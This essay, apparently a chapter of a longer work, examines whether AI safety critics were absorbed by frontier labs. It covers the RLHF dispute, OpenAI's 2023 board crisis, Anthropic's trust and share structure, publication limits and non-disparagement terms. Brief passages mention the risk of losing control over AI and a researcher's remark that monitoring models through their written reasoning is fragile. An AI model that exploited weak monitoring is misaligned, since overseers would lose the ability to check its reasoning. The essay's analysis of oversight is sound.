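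DeepMind's leaders had bet on agents that learn in simulated worlds, and gave language models relatively little attention until Irving arrived from OpenAI. Irving and Jack Rae started the company's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which DeepMind presented as an advance in alignment. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo quotes him as saying afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

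Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. It argued that earlier researchers had a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no highly capable general system to study. Ngo replies that Anthropic was inventing the assistant to have something to align. But he credits the company with holding back its own chatbot before ChatGPT came out.

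Of the critics' demands, safer products cost the labs the least to meet, and meeting this demand made them money. Marks accepts this part of the history, and thinks alignment progress will almost inevitably speed up sales, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Cavour gained supporters and prestige from the republicans who joined him, and the labs gained both from the critics they hired, along with a technique for making their products.

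Parts of the history rest on memory and on what colleagues told Ngo. He has withdrawn one claim, that Amodei was unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size, after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months. Ngo's charge is that the researchers set out to advance safety faster than capabilities, did something close to the opposite, and have mostly not said so. He doesn't claim that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and he thinks nobody can reliably work out whether it was.

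### The dispute over human feedback

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When he started on it in 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in the method's deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would move on to those problems, and had always expected it to be inadequate for very capable systems.

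Christiano also thinks human feedback made little difference to ChatGPT's success. He believes imitation learning, in which a model copies good example answers, works nearly as well. ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the user and made it easy for anyone to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good these models had become. He guesses that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

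Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of the product's success to human feedback. The two disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano readily accepted that, and guessed that it would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. Not releasing ChatGPT at all might have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money sped up progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, because more of it went directly to the most general systems. He also saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies.

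Ngo sides with Habryka and cites OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT. The people OpenAI paid to judge answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Human feedback is hard to call a minor improvement if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size. Ngo finds it suspicious that Christiano's defence omits this result.

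The result is weaker evidence than it looks. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, pointed out to Ngo that OpenAI had trained the small model to please its labelers, so the model was probably not as good as their preference for it suggested. Ngo first said that this didn't change his point much, then conceded that allowing for this effect could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

Ngo treats this as a direct test of Christiano's claim because he takes the large model to have already learned by imitation. But the InstructGPT team described the two models as differing only in that InstructGPT was fine-tuned on human data, which included example answers to imitate. The headline result therefore shows that imitation and feedback together can beat sheer size, but not how much feedback adds to imitation, which is what the two men disagree about. At equal size, the labelers preferred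 InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. That fell to about 71 percent when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, so the examples closed some of the gap but left most of it.

Two models that OpenAI released in 2022 offer a better comparison. The first was trained to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and its successor had full training on human feedback. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had run small Turing tests on the older model found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. The two models may have learned from different data, though, which could account for some of the difference between them. Habryka and Ngo both mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which was often hostile to users and apparently wasn't trained on human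 feedback. But Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

This evidence suggests that human feedback made chatbots noticeably better and easier to sell, but it doesn't show how long the companies would have needed to find it, or a substitute, by themselves. Christiano thinks somebody was bound to do it. If so, his work did less harm, but also less good by the same amount, since others would also have supplied the foundation for later safety work. He answers that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters, which is true, but it applies to the harm too. One reply to Ngo calls the general mistake a kind of accounting fraud, in which people take credit for the good effects of their work and assume that the bad ones would have happened anyway.

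### What the researchers did not say

Ngo looked for public criticism Christiano had made of OpenAI while working there, and found only an endorsement of its safety team. He grants that people rarely criticise their employers in public, but thinks anyone who wants to influence the world, especially the leader of a movement, has to be willing to. Christiano was widely trusted and had been right about how AI would develop, so outsiders took his presence as a sign that OpenAI's strategy was sound, including the parts he was arguing against in private. OpenAI got this benefit without having to change its plans or have Christiano say anything he disbelieved.

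Ngo says that he did no better. He recently reread an old post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it, he thinks because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that fast progress was safer, because better methods that came later would be able to use a large stock of idle computing power and would cause a sudden jump. Ngo says he flinched away from the thought that Altman might not mean it. He stopped believing it when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the stock.

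Some of the silence at DeepMind was policy. A former DeepMind communications staffer, replying to Ngo, says that around 2018 the company guided researchers to answer questions about extinction risk by calling such talk science-fiction alarmism, then to move on to health and climate. The pressure came from middle managers who didn't think very capable AI was near. Insiders campaigned for months to get the rule relaxed, and won permission to say in public what many outside critics were already saying.

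Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, doubts that people experience any of this as selling out. In Kulveit's account, hardly anyone decides to endanger the world for money. Instead, people's beliefs shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people are better at justifying their choices. This is plausible, but outsiders can't distinguish such a shift from an honest change of mind.

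Some people also don't fit the theory. Leo Gao of OpenAI remembers telling colleagues at the time that the honesty argument for WebGPT was obviously wrong, and worked on neither WebGPT nor ChatGPT. Gao agrees with much of the history but sees no evidence in it that his own reasoning was wrong, and Ngo names him as one of the few who now handle the question of public criticism better. Another reply points out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small theory organisation, an odd move for people seeking influence. Ngo answers that a few years at a famous company bring most of the available prestige. That may be right, but it means the theory can explain both staying and leaving.

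Kulveit's other objection is more awkward for Ngo. Early in 2023 the Prague group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning. It published none of them, and for the next two years or so it had trouble keeping people and raising money. People don't get credit for holding back ideas like these. But Daniel Kokotajlo, Ngo's leading example of integrity, has an audience partly because he used to work at OpenAI, and the same is true of Ngo. A young researcher who wants people to listen to their criticism of the labs in five years might reasonably conclude that they should join one first.

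### What company researchers study

If employment changes what critics work on, their publications should show it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and co-authors, 2025) compared safety and reliability research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that from six American universities, using 1,178 papers drawn from 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear once a product is in use, such as bias, declined. The study also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, and on features that persuade or addict users.

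This is roughly what one would expect if companies pay for research that improves the product and neglect research that might embarrass them. It is much weaker evidence that they have absorbed the safety critics. Most of these critics wanted companies to study alignment and test models before release, so the complaint belongs mainly to people who worry about present-day harms. Counting papers also can't show whether researchers changed subjects after joining a company or were already working on those subjects and joined for that reason. To find out, someone would have to follow the same people from before they were hired.

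Marks publishes less than before because some of the work is dull and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes the models more valuable, and publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who want to win the commercial race. The papers missing from the published record are therefore likely to be the ones in which safety and sales overlap most.

*Safetywashing* tested whether scores on safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable in general. One of its authors, replying to Ngo, said that scores on about half of the benchmarks did. A company can improve its results on that half by building a more capable model, which it was going to do anyway. Research on the other half would be harder to explain as product development.

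### The case for joining

Carlsmith gives the best defence of joining a frontier lab, partly because he concedes so much. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future at 10 percent or more, thinks Anthropic could cause that, and says no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He writes that in a wiser world, no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

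Carlsmith joined Anthropic because other companies will carry on whether or not it does. A company at the frontier can do things that outsiders can't, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models and publishing what it finds, or showing legislators that a safety rule is workable. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that they outweigh its contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. Slowing AI down only gives people more time, so somebody has to use that time to learn how to make the systems safe.

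He took precautions against the silence Ngo describes. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he agreed with the company beforehand that he could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he speaks only for himself and keeps its communications staff informed. He says that if this arrangement stops working, he will take it as a strong reason to leave.

So far he has not softened his demands. In a later essay, written as an employee but in his own name, Carlsmith argues that the world should prepare to slow AI development or stop it for a time. He wants companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and wants it to be illegal for them to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear standards. The company that pays him could then no longer decide on its own to build a model.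 He also disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety work to concentrate on a slowdown, but he held that view before he joined.

This is good evidence against the idea that a salary always silences a critic. It is weaker evidence about the typical recruit, since Carlsmith arrived with a long public record and could negotiate terms that a new graduate might not get. His equity weakens the case. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why someone whose job is to judge Claude's design would accept a stake that could lose a lot of value if he judged the design unsafe. Carlsmith had already acknowledged the risk and said he would manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. His freedom to speak also doesn't show that the company will act on what he says. He is wary of any case for joining that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing at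 crippling cost to its business.

Marks is even more doubtful about influence from within. He writes that the argument that safety-minded staff give the cause political leverage inside a lab is currently weak, and that such leverage will fade quickly as AI systems take over more of the research. In his experience, Anthropic's leaders respond to good arguments, but he doesn't think pressure from employees is much of the reason. He finds it plausible that some safety researchers at the labs should leave for independent or government testing bodies.

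### Ten critics

Carlsmith and Marks both weigh what one more person would add. Judgements of this kind can have a bad combined result even if each one is correct, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose there are ten safety critics and one lab. Each critic who joins the lab wins improvements worth 2. Those who stay out can campaign together for something bigger, such as a law. The campaign wins 20 if at least six critics stay out, and nothing otherwise.

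| Critics inside | Won by insiders | Won from outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The total is highest, at 28, when four critics are inside and six are outside. Each of the first four to join adds 2 without weakening the campaign. The fifth also contributes 2 but ends the campaign, so the total drops by 18. Each later recruit adds 2, bringing the total to 20 when all ten are inside. Nine of the ten moves both look like gains to the person making them and raise the total.

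The fifth critic would stay out if they knew they were the fifth. In practice, nobody knows how many people a campaign needs or how many others are about to accept an offer. A critic who thought they were equally likely to be anywhere in the queue would see a one in ten chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 2, against a certain gain of 2. Any salary at all then makes accepting the better choice. Going back is harder, because once all ten are inside, a critic who resigns alone gives up 2 without restarting the campaign, which needs six people.

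The result depends on the figure of 20. Someone who thinks outside pressure will never win anything should want all ten critics inside, and much of the disagreement between Ngo and the people he criticises is probably about this number. In the example, insiders also contribute nothing to the campaign, which is unfair to Carlsmith. It also leaves out former employees like Kokotajlo, who may help the campaign more than people who never joined a lab.

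Ngo suggests that people facing such choices should assume they are choosing for many others too. This doesn't help in the example, because everyone joining and everyone staying out both yield 20. To reach 28, someone has to decide who joins and who doesn't, and nobody in the field has the authority to do that. One person who replied to Ngo complains that AI safety has no boss, so junior people copy whatever the most admired researcher is doing, often without knowing why.

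## Critics who founded or governed the companies

A researcher who joins a lab can at best persuade the people in charge. Some of those who worried early about AI wanted to be in charge themselves, so they founded companies or took board seats with the power to dismiss a chief executive. They moved in groups, as the Italian syndicalists did when they joined the nationalists after 1900, a shift Gramsci called the transformism of whole groups. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up their own organizations, whereas the syndicalists joined an existing camp and backed a war that others had planned.

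### OpenAI's founding and the crisis of November 2023

Early in 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit with no need to earn anyone a financial return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building general AI first, and to help that rival instead.

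Donations could not pay for enough computing power, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit that could take investors' money. It capped investors' returns, and the earliest investors could receive at most a hundred times what they put in. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

Formally, this money bought no control. The nonprofit's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, governed the company, and its directors had to put the mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of any investor's interests. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive or a fellow director without anyone else's approval. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

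On Friday 17 November the other four fired Altman and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he then resigned. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said that Altman had not told the board in advance that ChatGPT was coming out, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever had also written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

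The reversal went quickly:

- Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the board named Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- Within hours Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there.
- On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the firing.
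- Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

The directors kept their legal powers, but they could have prevailed and still lost OpenAI's staff. Microsoft was ready to hire the employees, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers that trained its models. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That was a fair reading of the mission, but it persuaded almost none of the employees, many of whom also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

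The directors probably failed partly because of money and partly because they had prepared badly. They had no lasting successor ready and hardly any allies among the staff, and they explained so little that employees had to guess what Altman had done. Gramsci complained that Mazzini stirred people up without a programme of government, and the criticism fits the directors rather well. A board with a better case and a credible replacement might have held out, so one botched attempt can't show that every such attempt would fail.

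It is also unclear how much the episode had to do with AI safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, and that exactly what happened is still contested. So November 2023 tested whether directors could remove a chief executive whose word they no longer trusted, not whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But directors who don't trust the chief executive can't oversee safety either, since most of what they know about it comes from the chief executive.

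None of this looks like absorption, because the Moderates would have given Toner, McCauley and Sutskever posts. Toner and McCauley instead lost their seats, and six months later argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and helped found a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

### Nonprofit control after the crisis

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general who supervise charities in California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. They accepted a revised plan, which took effect that October. According to Stokel-Walker, the business is now a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit, renamed the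 OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it. The foundation can still appoint and remove every director of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own safety thresholds.

That last power comes close to a binding outside check, and the old board had nothing so specific. But OpenAI conceded it to two public officials who had the legal authority to object, and there is little sign that critics inside the company secured it.

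The effectiveness of the committee's power depends on who uses it. Under OpenAI's own safety framework, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene against that decision. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks this settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did, but says of those directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board.

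In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined Kolter on the OpenAI board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He adds that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and asks people to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

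Richard Ngo complained that outsiders took Christiano's silence during his earlier years at OpenAI for approval. This time Christiano published his disagreement when he joined, and his seat gives him a share in a real veto. Neither fact guarantees that the committee will stop a release. Aprill points out that companies like this have to disclose so little that outsiders can hardly tell how well they are governed. The agreement with the attorneys general also may not last. A scholar quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it if the company's structure made it harder to sell shares to the public at a good price.

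### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, among them the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now its chief executive and president. They reasoned, much as Altman had in 2015, that other people were going to build powerful AI and the leading company was not careful enough, so a more careful company should be at the front too. Google's lead had helped bring about OpenAI, OpenAI's lead helped bring about Anthropic, and each new company gave the other founders another rival to worry about.

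Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, but its founders thought this was too weak. The company explained that this legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. So in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the trustees were to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, and to get advance notice of certain major actions.

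The trustees' appointees became a majority in April 2026, with four seats on a board that had grown to seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous LessWrong user loops (2026), reports that one of the four resigned in May and that the trustees had still not replaced him in October, although they had the right to a majority. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the two Amodeis, with Dario Amodei entitled to break a tie.

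Anthropic changed the arrangement when it went public. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed on 26 October to sell shares, the company set out five classes of stock:

| Holder | Votes on | Could block |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Four of seven directors, one of them subject to an extra approval | Nothing directly, but directors it chose could block whatever the board decides |
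| The seven founders (Class F) | 50.1 percent of general votes, including those for the other three directors | Anything that needs a general shareholder vote |
| Other employees (Class E) | A few limited matters | The trust's choice for one seat, if it comes to a vote |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | The other 49.9 percent of general votes | Nothing, as long as most of the founders agree |
| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Nothing by voting |

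The founders hold Class F as a single share. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, and the share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

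The seat with the extra approval may matter more than its place in the table suggests. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, when the trust fills that seat or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote.

If the trustees decided that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model and that the board was wrong to allow it, they could not stop the release themselves. They could replace three of the seven directors at will, but to get a fourth vote they would need the consent of the committee or of the staff. The founders' three directors would presumably side with management. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees defeated their board in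 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's could do so by voting.

Accounts of the trust's direct powers conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) cites the filing, in which Anthropic denies that the trustees have any authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be roughly true if the trust acts only through the directors it picks. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to refer a risky release to the board. Without one, even a friendly majority might hear of the release too late.

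The type of trustee has also changed. The original five included Christiano. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That seems fair, but trustees who made their reputations elsewhere may also find it easier to say no to the company.

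The offering closed on 20 November. It totalled about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion of non-voting stock that Anthropic sold privately to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and that some of their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses the rent. Zinner found no sign that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. But Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and it can pay them only by selling far more AI than it does today, so its suppliers have an interest in that growth even without votes.

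### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The clearest case of Anthropic's leaders putting money at risk for a principle came before the share sale. The company had supplied Claude to the US military since 2025 under a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Dario Amodei said current models were too unreliable for such weapons, but allowed that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

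At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth relied on two laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, while some employees of rival labs signed a letter backing Anthropic's position.

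Anthropic went to court. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) still listed the dispute as unresolved. *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case there. Anthropic had separately challenged the order under the other law in an appeals court in Washington, so the California ruling did not necessarily end the dispute.

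The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Mowshowitz puts its sales for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the full $200 million was just over 1 percent of one quarter's revenue. The label was a much greater threat because other customers might have dropped Claude to protect their own business with the government. Anthropic's executives told the court that it could cost the company billions that year. Outsiders can't easily tell how much business Anthropic lost, but its sales still grew by 45 percent between the second quarter and the third.

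A concession that hurts a company counts against absorption only if the company had no other good reason to make it, and the evidence in Anthropic's case is mixed. Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within a day or so of Trump's order, and a reputation for standing firm probably helps Anthropic recruit. But Amodei could hardly have counted on these benefits when the defence secretary was threatening the company, and signing would have been safer for a leader who cared only about sales. Anthropic's refusal is also less than a year old, and it may not last, since Google's withdrawal from Project Maven did not.

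Anthropic refused to allow a use of its product, but it kept training and releasing stronger models throughout the dispute, and the Pentagon found another supplier the same day. Slowing down would hurt Anthropic far more than turning away a customer, and its leaders have been much less willing to do it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June, days after confidentially filing to go public, the company suggested that a slowdown in AI development might benefit the world, provided that its peers around the globe agreed and someone could enforce it. Mowshowitz similarly reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

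### Did anyone absorb them?

There is a good deal of evidence for the view that the market absorbed Anthropic's founders. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the charge that they gave early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities and would release only second-best models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly saying that the policy had changed. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Many safety critics regard that process as the most dangerous of all, and it is the main reason Christiano gives for thinking that a loss of control could come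 soon.

This account works only if the founders gave something up, which is doubtful in Amodei's case. He was already pushing to scale up the GPT models at OpenAI. He seems never to have objected to building powerful AI as such, only to how others were doing it, and he has not obviously changed his mind about that. Those who backed or joined Anthropic because they believed it would stay behind the frontier have a better claim to have lost something. They resemble the republicans who followed Garibaldi and found that he had conquered the south for a king.

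The founders look more like Gramsci's Moderates, who belonged to the class they spoke for. Anthropic's founders own a large business, supply its ideas and hire many of the people who might otherwise campaign against it. Since November, nobody has been able to outvote them in a general shareholder vote as long as most of them agree. It makes little sense to say that another group has absorbed them.

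One can object that the founders rule in name only, like the old landowners whom Gramsci called a governing caste, because competitors and creditors leave them no real choice. The accounts only partly support this objection. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year after September 2026. Mowshowitz estimates that the company already had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and Zinner estimates that it kept $117 billion from the sale of shares. It could therefore meet that year's commitments without any sales and have most of the money left. Halting for a few months would be expensive and would let OpenAI and Google gain ground, but the founders could afford it and shareholders could not vote it down. They probably could not afford a halt of several years, because the company has promised $900 billion to suppliers.

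So "absorbed" is the wrong word for the founders. If Anthropic does not pause when its own tests suggest that it should, the more likely explanation is that its seven founders, who have the power to pause, decided against it because they think the world is safer with Anthropic in front. They may be right. Their critics now have to argue with that judgement rather than about who has captured whom.

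That judgement may not outlast the people who hold it. When too few founders remain to keep the Class F share in force, public shareholders will elect three directors and the trust four. The trust's rules may not be permanent either. Before the share sale, Fortune reported, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Changing the structure now would require several parties to agree. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

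## What happens to dissent inside the companies

When executives at a frontier lab tire of arguing with a safety critic on their staff, they can give the critic's project too little computing power, delay a paper, attach conditions to shares, break up a team or dismiss the critic. Gramsci thought that a ruling group whose appeal was fading would turn from attracting people to constraining them, and these are the constraints available to a company. Nearly all the well-documented examples come from OpenAI. It may treat critics worse than other labs do, or it may just have more former employees and more reporters watching it.

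### The promise to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the work over that period.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023 and none of what it bought later. If the company's capacity had doubled every year, that fifth would have shrunk to 1.25 percent of the total after four years without OpenAI breaking its promise.

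The team apparently did not get even that. In May 2024 Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked, reported that its computing budget never came near 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike and Sutskever both left that month, in the same week. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune (2024) mentioned their exits alongside those of three other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

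OpenAI did not publish how much computing power the team used, so insiders' claims are the only evidence for the size of the shortfall. The team did produce research, including a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Chips were also scarce across the company after ChatGPT became popular, and product teams probably complained too. But a reserved share is only useful during a shortage, and OpenAI seems to have stopped honoring the team's share when chips became scarce.

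Nobody had to silence Leike to do this, because a critic can speak freely in every meeting and still lose if someone else decides which experiments run.

### Getting a paper cleared

Around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish as they turned research into products, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a finding would look. The former employee added that this influenced which projects people chose, since few want to spend months on a paper that may never be published. If so, the papers a company blocks are only a small part of the research its review prevents.

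People who gave their names have made similar complaints:

- Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish on the risks of very capable AI, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what was fit to print.
- Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported his exit that October. Brundage wrote that the limits on publishing had become too much for him, though he thought some limits reasonable and had helped to write OpenAI's.
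- Tom Cunningham, an economist, told colleagues in a farewell message that his research team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Windows Central, retelling a report by WIRED, adds that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, rejected this in an internal memo. Kwon's argument was that a company which puts AI into the world has to act on the problems as well as study them.

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that managers at DeepMind held back papers on commercially important topics for six months. One researcher said the company would not allow a paper showing that its Gemini models were less capable or less safe than rivals' models.

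All of these people had complaints, and researchers whose papers went through smoothly had no reason to contact a reporter. Transformer's main funder also funds much independent AI safety work, so its readers are likely to be sympathetic to the complaints. The most damaging part of its account is a former OpenAI researcher's remark that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. A rule meant to protect trade secrets should delay good and bad news equally, so one that mostly delays bad news is protecting the company's image.

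Employees do disclose bad news, though sometimes the people who do so are too senior for the company to stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that researchers' ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning is fragile and getting worse.

### Shares in exchange for silence

OpenAI pays its staff partly in units that entitle them to a share of its profits. Employees earn these units gradually, and by the time they leave, the units can be worth more than everything else they own. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose units they had already earned. Documents that Piper published a few days later showed that OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales in which they turned units into cash, which was close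 to taking the units away, because they had no public market.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth. His online remarks about it were among the first public signs that the terms existed.

Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been there, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published company documents that contained the clawback terms and had Altman's signature. The signature shows that he approved the documents, though he may not have read them. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released people from promises they had made, except where the company had made the same promise in return, but ordinary confidentiality duties remained.

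Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that some of the agreements were unclear about whether the signer could mention the terms. He said that Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

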